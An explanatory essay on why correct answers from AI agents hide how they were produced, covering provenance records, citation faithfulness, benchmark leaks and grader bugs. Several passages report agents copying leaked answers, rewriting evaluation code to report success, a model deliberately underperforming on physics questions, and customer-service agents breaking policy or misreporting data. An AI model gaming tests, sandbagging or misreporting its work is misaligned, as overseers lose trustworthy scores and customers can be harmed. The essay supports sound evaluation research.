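# Provenance and Execution Traces for AI Agents: What a Correct Answer Does Not Show About How It Was Produced

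## What an agent's answer, its trace and its provenance are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. It may search the web, open documents, run code or change files before it answers a question. The answer is the last product of the run. The trace consists of the run's recorded artifacts and events: inputs, retrieved text, tool calls and their results, messages, and output. Provenance is the set of relations among the items in the trace, such as which step used which document, which passage a sentence derives from, and which evidence supports which claim.

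Developers commonly score agents by final-answer accuracy, the share of tasks on which the final output, or the final state of the environment, matches what the grader expects. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 71 works, notes that "even a correct answer does not reveal which evidence supported its claims", whether the tool calls were justified, how stored memory shaped the agent's decisions, or where a failure began.

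### How a run proceeds

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that works on the user's own machine. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, a note on which folders and network connections the model's commands may touch, and finally the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer text. This can happen hundreds of times for a single user request, until the model returns a final message. A coding agent's main product is usually the code it has changed on the disk rather than this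 message.

The harness can record every request and result because they all pass through it, but it cannot record the computation inside the model. In Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Even the full text of the reasoning would show little about how the model produced its answer because, as Wang and colleagues point out, that text is also model output, not an observation of the process.

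Whoever builds a grader decides how much of this it receives. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript (its usual word for the trace) from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Graders can examine either, but Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It often prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Anthropic's own model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result.

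This advice is sensible for measuring ability, but it means that a grader of final answers receives only a string of text or a database entry, with no record of how the agent produced it. Anthropic's engineers make up for this by not taking a score at face value until someone has read the transcripts.

### Three runs with the same answer

In an invented example, a hospital runs an agent that answers questions about clinical trials. The agent has one standing rule, which is that it must not take clinical figures from press material. A doctor asks how much a certain treatment reduced a symptom. The agent answers "14%" and cites the trial report. The figure is correct and appears in a table in the report.

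In run A the agent searched for the report, opened it and took the figure from the table. In run B the search also returned the report, and the harness placed its text in the prompt, but the model produced "14%" from memory, having seen the figure in training. It added the citation afterwards because the report was in the prompt and gave the same figure. In run C the agent opened a press summary of the trial, copied "14%" from it, and cited the trial report, which it had never opened.

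The three outputs are identical. A grader that compares them with the expected "14%" passes all three, and so does one that checks the citation against the report. For research agents, Anthropic also recommends a groundedness check, which verifies that the sources the agent retrieved support its claims. All three runs pass this check too, because the press summary also contains the figure.

The trace is more helpful for run C, because it contains a call that opened a press page and no call that opened the report. But runs A and B can leave identical traces, each with a search, a report and an answer. In this invented case we stipulate what happened inside the model, but an investigator with two real logs wouldn't have that information.

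One can ask four separate questions about the answer.

| Question | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the cited source support it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did that source influence it during the run? | Yes | No | No |
| Was the way there permitted? | Yes | Yes | No |

These questions can have different answers in other cases too. If the trial's statisticians had made a mistake, the report would support a false claim. If the agent had cited a different paper that discusses the treatment without giving the figure, the claim would be true but the citation would not support it. And if an agent used somebody else's password to reach the right table, its answer would be true, supported and actually taken from the source, but the agent would have had no permission to get it that way.

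Run B is common enough to measure. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines six fairly small open models and attributes 1.2% to 15.7% of their citable claims to memory rather than the retrieved text, depending on the model. Rewarding models for right answers does not seem to fix the problem, according to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026). On forbidden or unforeseen routes, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will discover.

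### Support, influence and citation

A piece of evidence supports a claim if its content justifies the claim, whether or not the agent used that evidence. In Wang and colleagues' test for support, a reader takes the source's content as given and asks whether it raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold fixed in advance. A third party can apply the test by reading the table and the sentence, without access to the log. The trial report supported "14%" before any agent ran. If the table gave 13.6%, or gave 14% only for patients over sixty, two careful people could disagree about whether it supports the answer, so they would need to agree beforehand on how strict the threshold should be.

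An item influenced the agent if it changed what the agent did or said, whether or not it justifies that action or statement. The test is counterfactual. If the journal had corrected the table to 11% the day before, run A would have answered "11%". Run B would still have answered "14%", and so would run C unless somebody had also corrected the press summary. To detect influence, somebody has to remove or alter the source and run the agent again, or find some substitute for doing so, because comparing the report with the answer can't reveal it.

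Support and influence can each occur without the other, so influence is not a stronger grade of support. Run B shows support without influence. Wang and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a false item in an agent's memory causes an action but does not justify it.

A source can also influence an answer indirectly, which the table above does not show. In run C, whoever wrote the press summary presumably got the figure from the trial report, so the report influenced the answer through the summary. In run B, the report itself may have been in the training data. The third question is therefore only whether the agent drew on the source it names during that run. Indirect influence still matters to anyone checking the figure, because a press officer can round a number or confuse two of them.

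A citation is the agent's own statement that a source supports a claim. It can be wrong about whether the source supports the claim, whether the source influenced the answer, or both. Wang and colleagues sort the links in a provenance record by where they come from. The harness emits instrumented links, a person or a model judges inferred links afterwards, and the agent asserts declared links. A citation is a declared link, the kind they rank as weakest.

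*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions that a citation must meet to be faithful. The model must have retrieved the cited document, the document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. The citation in run A meets all three. The one in run B fails the third, a failure that Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The one in run C fails both the first and the third. (Other authors use "faithful" for support alone, which has caused much confusion.) In Wallat and colleagues' example, a model states that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The output is the same whether the model took the fact from the document or could have produced it without the document, so they conjecture that judging faithfulness requires examining the process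 as well as the citation.

Permission differs from the rest because the trace cannot supply the rule. A log can show that the agent opened a press page, but that is a breach only because the hospital's policy forbids it. Wang and colleagues' vocabulary has no relation linking an action to the policy that permitted it. They list such a relation as an open candidate, which existing schemes express only indirectly.

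### Provenance before agents

People who manage data were working on provenance well before language models. In April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a family of twelve documents for recording and exchanging provenance. It built on an earlier W3C group's collection of use cases and survey of the literature. *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which can be used to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

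The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart or a car. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Relations connect these types. An activity uses one entity and generates another, and one entity may derive from another.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of Betty, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She uses the provenance record to trace the chart back to the activity that created it, then to the data grouped by region, and then to the government dataset that data came from. The record also identifies Derek, who did the work, and his employer, Chart Generators Inc. Betty still does not know whether the chart is wrong, but she has a short list of places where an error could have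 entered.

In PROV, "agent" has a wider sense than in the rest of the subject and can mean a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In the trial example, both the AI agent and the hospital would qualify. PROV also has a relation called delegation, for software that acts on behalf of an organisation that keeps some of the responsibility.

Much of an agent run fits this scheme directly. The trial report is an entity, the model's answering step is an activity, and the answer is a new entity. But W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which formally defines the scheme, warns that an activity can use one entity and generate another that does not derive from it. For example, a painter may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. The same is true of run B, where the answering step received the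 report and generated an answer that did not come from it. W3C left open how to establish that a derivation holds, though for a chart that Derek compiled, one could ask him.

PROV also has no relation for support or contradiction. Of the nine relations that Wang and colleagues use for agent runs, these are the only two without a counterpart in PROV, because both require somebody to compare contents and PROV records only how things came about. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the logs of research agents for a similar gap. The logs hold the queries, the retrieved papers and the executed code, but don't link each claim to its evidence.

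### Who needs to know

The table in the trial report confirms "14%" for anyone who opens it, whatever the agent did, so a doctor who only wanted the figure might reasonably say that all three runs served equally well. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage that did not produce a claim lacks the power to confirm it, which seems too strong. But in run B the doctor does lose a reason to trust the next answer, which may be about a trial that the model remembers badly or whose authors have since corrected their table. Opening every source also takes time. Rasheed and colleagues observe that a research agent can write a fluent report in minutes, and that a careful reader's main work is then tracing which passage supports which sentence.

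The agent's developer needs to know whether a success will repeat, and whether a failure was the agent's fault or the grader's. Anthropic reads transcripts largely for the second reason. A regulator is more likely to begin with the fourth question. The *PROV Model Primer* lists checking that the steps behind a result complied with given requirements as one use of provenance. A hospital whose agent took clinical figures from the press could not defend itself by showing that the figures were right.

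A court may have to decide who is answerable for an outcome, which requires knowing what influenced it. Wang and colleagues caution that a log can show that one component of a system sent a message to another, but not that the outcome would have been different without the message. Holding the sender responsible therefore requires an inference, which must be supported by a rerun or a reasoned judgment.

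The last party is the rival claimant. W3C lists crediting originators among the uses of provenance information. Suppose an agent announces a finding, and a research group says the agent took it from the group's unpublished draft. Both sides agree that the finding is true, and they may agree that the draft supports it. They disagree only about whether the draft influenced the agent and whether the agent was allowed to use it.

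## How correct answers can hide the way they were reached

In the hospital example, three different runs ended in the same "14%", and a grader that compared the answer with the expected figure passed all of them. The example is invented, but any test that scores only the end of a run will pass every run that ends in the correct answer, however the run reached it.

Let f(r) be the output of a run r, and let g be a grader that receives only this output and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A run can take thousands of steps and output a single number, so many different runs can share an output. If two runs r₁ and r₂ have the same output, then g(f(r₁)) = g(f(r₂)), whatever g checks for. So if r₁ used the trial report and r₂ used a forbidden press page, the score does not show the difference.

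If two agents give identical answers to a thousand questions, they have the same accuracy, even if one copied every answer from a key and the other solved the problems. A better grader cannot distinguish them if it receives only the output, and adding questions does not help if their answers still match. The evaluator has to collect something besides the output, or change the task so that copying and solving lead to different answers.

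Some benchmarks grade the final state of a database instead of a message. In that case, f(r) is the database state, and the same argument applies. An agent that asks the customer before charging her card may leave the same row in the bookings table as an agent that charges it without asking.

This argument proves only that some pairs of runs can't be told apart by score. Such pairs might be rare in practice. If careful runs usually get the answer and careless ones usually miss it, a correct answer is also some evidence of care. The argument applies to traces too, because a trace captures only part of a run, and runs A and B in the hospital example could leave the same one. Somebody has to read the logs to find out how often good scores hide bad runs.

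### Scores that are too high

Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and ten co-authors read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, which came out in May 2026 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They grouped the problems they found and compared these groups with reports by testing organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

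Their taxonomy follows three inferences that people draw from a benchmark score: that the agent has the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. When an ability fails to carry over, the problem is often the quality of what the agent produced. For instance, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The other two inferences depend more on how the agent got its result.

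An agent can score too high by finding the answer instead of working it out. In Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must extract a secret string, some agents found write-ups online that contained the strings. Agents on SWE-bench could look up later versions of the code in the repository's git history, where human programmers had already fixed the bug. METR has documented agents that rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. Kirgis and colleagues concede that finding a leaked answer also takes some skill, possibly an important one, but it is not the skill the designers set out to test.

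The taxonomy lists cases but gives few rates. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search part of the logs for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by browsing the web, they found eight cases in which the agent came across the expected answer, either in a copy of the benchmark on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a research paper.

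There were only eight cases, and the agent did not always use what it had found. Kapoor and colleagues describe three examples. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer and carried on without it. In another, GPT-4.1 found the answer in the summary of a paper and decided to solve the task anyway. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that the dataset existed for benchmarking AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues cite this work as an example of agents that "proceeded to copy answers", but that cannot be true of all eight cases. If a log contains the answer key, we know that the agent was exposed to it, but we need further evidence to show that it influenced the agent's answer.

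Anthropic has had the same issue with its own models. In March 2026 it corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had used leaked solutions to reach some answers on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved detection method had flagged 11 such problems in the runs where several agents worked together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents got 8 of them right again, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the agents solved only 5 of them without the leaks.

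The reruns show that the agents could often answer correctly without the leak, but not that they did so in the original runs. Anthropic marked three flagged answers from the single-agent Opus 4.6 run wrong instead of rerunning the questions, which is simpler and probably a little harsh.

Sometimes the developers leak the answers themselves. Kapoor and colleagues tested an agent that came with τ-bench (TAU-bench), a customer-service benchmark in which the agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and looks up or changes records in a database. The agent's prompt included sample conversations to imitate, some of them taken from the test itself. The agent had only read the prompt its developers wrote, so it had not cheated in any ordinary sense. The team discovered the leak only after it had paid for the runs, when it had a model analyse the logs. According to the Princeton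 leaderboard's page for *TAU-bench Airline*, the maintainers removed the agent's results on 8 December 2025.

### Scores that are too low

Faults in a test can also make an agent score too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16%, according to Kirgis and colleagues. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. The research organisation Transluce improved an agent's performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing some missing software packages.

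In other cases, the model deliberately underperforms. In tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would count against it, so it should answer incorrectly. A deliberately wrong answer scores zero, just like one from a model that doesn't know any physics.

The most recent case concerns the same Princeton leaderboard. Its team had tested nine models inside two agents: Tool-Calling, written for τ-bench, and the Generalist, intended to work on any benchmark. The Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 airline tasks that involve the database. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced this gap to the grader. Without that finding, readers could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

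τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent one closing message and quit, and the simulated customer often did not send the signal. As a result the grader had scored only 51% of the Generalist's runs, against 98% of Tool-Calling's, and the software stored the others as failures. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap between the two agents closed.

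Most of the gain, however, comes from tasks that require the agent only to read the database. On these tasks, the rule passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, so the new passes may include both runs in which the agent served the user well and runs in which it did nothing useful. The corrected score does not distinguish between them. On tasks that do require a change, the rise was smaller, from 0.28 to 0.33, but more convincing, because the agent had made the required change itself in each of the 23 newly passed runs.

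Liu also found an error in the logs. To work out the correct final state, the grader runs a reference solution in the same simulated environment as the agent, and the environment adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. The grader's steps appear in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the list contains the whole correct sequence. A researcher who opened those records to see how the agent had worked would have been reading the grader's actions. The maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but did not change the scores or the archive.

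### Harmful steps behind correct results

An agent can complete a task in a way that should worry anyone who wants to deploy it, so its ability is not enough to infer that it is safe. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

A correct output can also follow from reasoning that an evaluator would want to know about. In one test, o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly, giving the same answer as a model whose reasoning never mentioned underperforming. In another, o3 searched the metadata of a coding task for a leaked solution and did not find one, so the output did not show that it had looked.

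Failures hide differences as well. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. In their airline logs, one agent faced a customer with a budget of $1,000 and charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. (This was the agent whose prompt contained test examples. The leak invalidates its score, but it did make the charge in the simulation.)

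The benchmark gives the same score to a refusal as to a $2,010 payment from the wrong account, though the customer would consider that payment an outcome too. The score is therefore not enough even for people who hold that only outcomes matter and that an unforeseen shortcut is simply a clever solution.

### How many successes break a rule

Two studies from March 2026 tried to count violations among successful runs. Both give striking percentages, and both percentages need some unpacking.

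*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to check an agent's trace against its instructions. It turns the instructions into rules, which for the airline agent include 68 on what it may write and 36 on the order of its steps. It also predicts which tool calls the agent should make in each task, then compares the trace with the rules and the predicted calls. Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from three models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score in 58 of its runs, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of these (83%).

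That figure makes the successes look worse than they probably were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced it several times since. More importantly, AgentPex counted 723 violations in all the Claude traces, successful or not, and 449 of them were of one formatting rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. GPT-4.1 broke this rule 29 times and o4-mini never did, so these violations mostly reflect a habit of one model. The habit may cause problems for some software, but it would hardly matter to a customer.

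The Claude traces also contain more serious lapses. In 30 instances the agent did not check that a change had gone through, and in 11 it did arithmetic in its message instead of using the calculator tool as instructed. These 41 instances come from both failed and successful runs. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of the 48 traces would still count without the formatting rule, so the number of successes with a serious violation is unknown.

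Whether a skipped check counts as a mistake can be debatable. In the study's main example, a customer asks the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and the agent cancels the right ones. AgentPex marks it down for not fetching the reservations again afterwards, but that step comes from a plan AgentPex itself had predicted, and the agent could reasonably rely on the tool's confirmation. A clearer problem was that o4-mini changed customers' accounts in seven instances without first verifying who they were.

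The second study is Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. The authors work at Amadeus, a travel technology company. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark but breaks procedure. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read each transcript together with the company's policy and checked six things:

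- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it told the customer it had done
- whether it reported data from its tools correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Each check gives 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation. If U is the benchmark's own result for the run, the stricter result is U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆, so a single violation turns a pass into a fail. The table shows how this changes the success rates that Cao and colleagues report. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

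| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

The stricter rule changes the ranking in retail, where Mistral beats Kimi on the ordinary score but loses to it on the stricter one. It also greatly lowers measured reliability. GPT-5 passed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation, and no other result was higher than 24%.

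Some of the rejected successes are plainly bad. One customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human with a note that described her as a Gold member. The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and had not changed the database. A human who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she was not entitled to.

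Kimi moved another customer to the right flights on the right day, which again earned full marks. But it told him his connecting flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 23:00. The new flights were cheaper, and he had asked for the refund on a certificate. When the tool rejected the certificate, Kimi put the $2,580 on his gift card without asking him.

Other rejected successes have much milder flaws. The rule treats an invented flight the same as a needless transfer to a human, or as a failure to mention the exception for cabin upgrades when saying that a basic economy ticket cannot be changed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weighting violations by severity would be better. The range of 27% to 78% is the share of successes with any flaw on the list, so the share with a dangerous flaw must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

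Cao and colleagues define a corrupt success as one the agent achieved through violations, but their formula checks only that a success and a violation occurred in the same run. The wrong departure time, for example, did not help Kimi change the booking. The point about scores still holds, because the benchmark did not detect the error. But "corrupt" suggests cheating, and many of these runs were merely careless.

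The judge seems fairly dependable when it reports a violation. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it had rejected and confirmed 124 of the rejections. They did not check in the same way for violations the judge had missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs among others, so its comparatively low 27% may partly reflect leniency.

The benchmark was at fault in a few cases. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 correctly refused, though it also tried to transfer her to a human after she had said she did not want that. It then found her a new flight for $186, which the policy permits. She agreed to the booking, but her message also contained the stop signal, so the conversation ended before the agent could book the flight. The run passed because the database had not changed. If the agent had been able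 to make the booking, the benchmark would have failed it.

### A dispute over an enzyme

In a benchmark, someone knows the right answer beforehand and can usually obtain the logs, but neither is true of a scientific discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for gene editing. In early October the new system's function was still unknown.

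Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected to the account of how Claude had made a CRISPR-like discovery. According to CNN's report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

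Anthropic addressed the most obvious suspicion in September 2026, saying that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them (*New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

Both sides can accept that the enzyme system is real, since its sequences are in the databases whichever account is right. The agents may have found it unaided, or Anthropic's staff may have used their own knowledge to steer them towards it. The Copenhagen material may have reached the model by a route that Anthropic has overlooked. Or two groups may have searched similar data and independently found the same thing, as happens fairly often in science.

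Testing each of these possibilities requires different records. For Mestre's explanation, the most useful records would be the instructions given to the 950 agents, any earlier searches, and any choices staff made about which candidates to pursue. If the first instruction named a particular enzyme family, the search was less independent than 21 hours of autonomous work suggests. If the instruction was broad and the logs show that the agents narrowed the search themselves, that would favour Anthropic's account.

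It is harder to establish whether the Copenhagen material played a part. The agents' logs would show whether its text entered their prompts, and access logs would show whether any employee had opened the team's conversations. But a model can also use what it learned in training, as in run B at the hospital, and a log of the search would not show that.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists data from users who had opted in among the model's training sources. The September statement may still be correct for the model that ran the search, or for the Copenhagen team's conversations in particular. An investigator would want to know which model ran the search, when its training data ended, and what settings the team's account had when they shared their work. If they shared it after the training data ended, the model cannot have learned it in training.

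The Copenhagen team would also have to open its records. Its dated notes and its side of the conversations would show what it had found by then, how much of this it had told Claude, and how closely its findings match what Anthropic announced. Anthropic has most of the other records, if anyone kept them.

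## When accuracy does say something about process

Investigators often have only the answers, because nobody kept the records or their owner won't release them. The answers can still provide information about how they were produced. Some pairs of runs get the same score whatever the grader checks, but if two ways of working succeed at different rates, their scores will diverge over enough questions, and investigators can calculate how quickly.

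### What a correct answer is worth

Take an agent that either reads the trial report or recalls the figure from training, as in runs A and B at the hospital, and suppose we know how often each method gives the right answer. By Bayes' theorem, one correct answer changes the odds as follows:

odds of reading after the answer = odds of reading before it × P(correct | reading) / P(correct | recall)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the odds don't change. The ratio for a wrong answer is calculated from the two failure rates instead.

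| Success rate when reading | Success rate when recalling | Ratio for a correct answer | Ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

In the first row, we learn nothing about how the answer was produced from either a success or a failure, however many questions we ask. The hospital is in this position if its model has memorized the trial literature well.

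In the second row, one correct answer is weak evidence of reading, but the evidence accumulates over many answers. If the answers are independent, their ratios multiply, so twenty correct answers give a combined ratio of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. But an agent that reads every time will get all twenty right only 12% of the time. Its most likely score is 18, and the two wrong answers lower the ratio to about 92. At 15 out of 20, the ratio is 0.43, which slightly favours recall.

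In the third row, the question is about a fact that a tester planted in a document and that the model could otherwise only guess. One correct answer to such a question is about as strong evidence that the agent read the document as eleven correct answers from the second row. The probability that the agent read it also depends on how likely that was beforehand. If we had good reason to think the agent was a hundred times as likely to skip the document as to read it, a ratio of 95 would leave the odds roughly even.

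The calculation also compares only the methods someone thought to include. Suppose a third agent copies from a leaked answer key and is always right. A score of twenty out of twenty favours reading over recall by 3,300 to 1, but it favours copying over reading by 8 to 1.

### From the agent's habits to a single claim

Multiplying the twenty ratios assumed that the agent worked the same way each time. The resulting 3,300 is therefore a comparison between an agent that always reads and one that always recalls, but most real agents probably do some of each.

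Suppose an agent reads for a share q of the questions and recalls the rest. With the success rates in the second row, its expected accuracy is 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 + 0.3q. If it scores 87% on a very long test, q must be about 0.9. Reading then produced 0.81/0.87, or 93%, of its correct answers, so a correct answer picked at random has a 7% chance of having come from memory. A longer test would measure q more precisely, but it would not remove that 7% chance.

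Even the 7% is an average over questions. The model may remember a famous trial's results almost as accurately as if it had the report, so a correct answer is very weak evidence of where the figure came from. The evidence may be much stronger when the trial is obscure. To judge whether the agent read the report before answering "14%", the doctor needs the success rates for that question, which probably nobody has measured.

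Planted facts don't remove this difficulty. They can show convincingly that the agent read the planted document, but the doctor asked about a real one. Applying the result to the real document assumes that the agent also reads reports of trials it saw in training, when it could answer from memory instead.

Independence is also easy to lose. If all twenty questions concern the same report, a model that memorized it will get most of them right, while one that didn't will miss many. In the extreme case, where the answers are either all right or all wrong, twenty answers provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 1.5 instead of 3,300. Asking one question twenty times has the same weakness, as does asking all the questions in one long run, where the agent can reuse an early document or repeat an early mistake. It is safer to draw the questions from unrelated sources and ask each in a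 fresh run.

### Tests in which the route changes the answer

How much a correct answer shows about process depends on the gap between the success rates, so a tester studying process should choose questions that widen it. A simple first step is to ask the model the questions with its search tools switched off and drop those it still answers correctly.

Invented facts give the widest gap. The hospital could add a report of a fictitious trial, with a result of 37%, to a test copy of its library. If the tester asks only whether the treatment worked, a guess is right half the time and the ratio cannot exceed 2. A guess at the percentage is right perhaps 1% of the time.

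The same test can detect what happened in run C, where the agent took its figure from a forbidden press page. The hospital adds a press summary of the invented trial that misprints the result as 39%. An agent that answers 39% has almost certainly used the press summary. An answer of 37% suggests that the agent used the report, but it may also have opened the press summary and preferred the report's figure.

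Unpublished facts work in much the same way until somebody publishes them. Questions about events after the model's training take less work to write, because nobody has to invent anything. But they can be easy to guess, since the final result of a trial often resembles interim results that the model may have seen. They also have to be replaced for the next model, which will have trained on the answers.

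With a fixed document collection, the agent can search only a frozen set of files. The tester can check that each fact appears in just one file and that none contains the answer key, which would have prevented the AssistantBench agents from coming across expected answers online. The agent can still answer from memory, as in Run B, so the test also needs facts that the model does not already know.

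Held-out variants keep the type of problem but change the names or numbers. An agent that solves the problems should score about the same on the old and new versions, while one that copied the old answers will do worse on the new ones. If a is the accuracy on the new versions, and a share s of the old answers came from a key that is always right, then the old score is s + (1 − s)a, so s = (old score − a)/(1 − a). A fall from 90% to 60% therefore implies that the agent copied 75% of the old answers. The formula assumes that both versions are equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee.

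Anthropic took a similar approach when it reran leaked BrowseComp questions, but it kept the questions and blocked the leaks. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8 of 11 correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 answered 5 of 11. If we take these results as the success rates without a leak and assume that a copied answer is always right, a correct answer was only 1.4 times as likely with copying as without it for Opus, and 2.2 times as likely for Sonnet. This evidence is too weak for anyone to have noticed the leak from correct answers alone.

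### Outputs that carry their own check

Some results can be verified without knowing how they were produced. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and have a computer check every step. If the proof passes, the theorem follows, whether a professor found the argument or a model copied it from a textbook. The organisers of a Lean leaderboard for AI accept any solution that is correct and passes their tests. They prefer problems with a publicly available solution in ordinary mathematical prose, because they want to measure how well an AI turns an argument into a formal proof.

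A valid proof may still prove something other than what its author announced. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee kept the proof private during its review. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the formal definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

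Douglas and colleagues wrote in their statement of 25 November that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. No proof checker could have found this fault, because references don't affect whether a proof is valid. An expert can often judge such a complaint by comparing the proof with the literature, because mathematicians generally expect an author to cite earlier work that a result builds on, regardless of how the author arrived at it. The finished proof may not show whether the model took the construction from the earlier work or worked it out again.

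The other case from that autumn began as a question about the provenance of a set of elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published for cryptography in 2000. The main ones have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p), where b comes from hashing a number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Cook (2026) writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that somebody could in principle choose b to weaken the encryption, and that the NSA was known to have put a backdoor in a random number generator.

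Jerry Solinas, who picked the seeds at the NSA, recalled hashing a humorous English sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his guess that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He died in 2023 without remembering the exact wording. Later that year, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* to anyone who could recover the original inputs.

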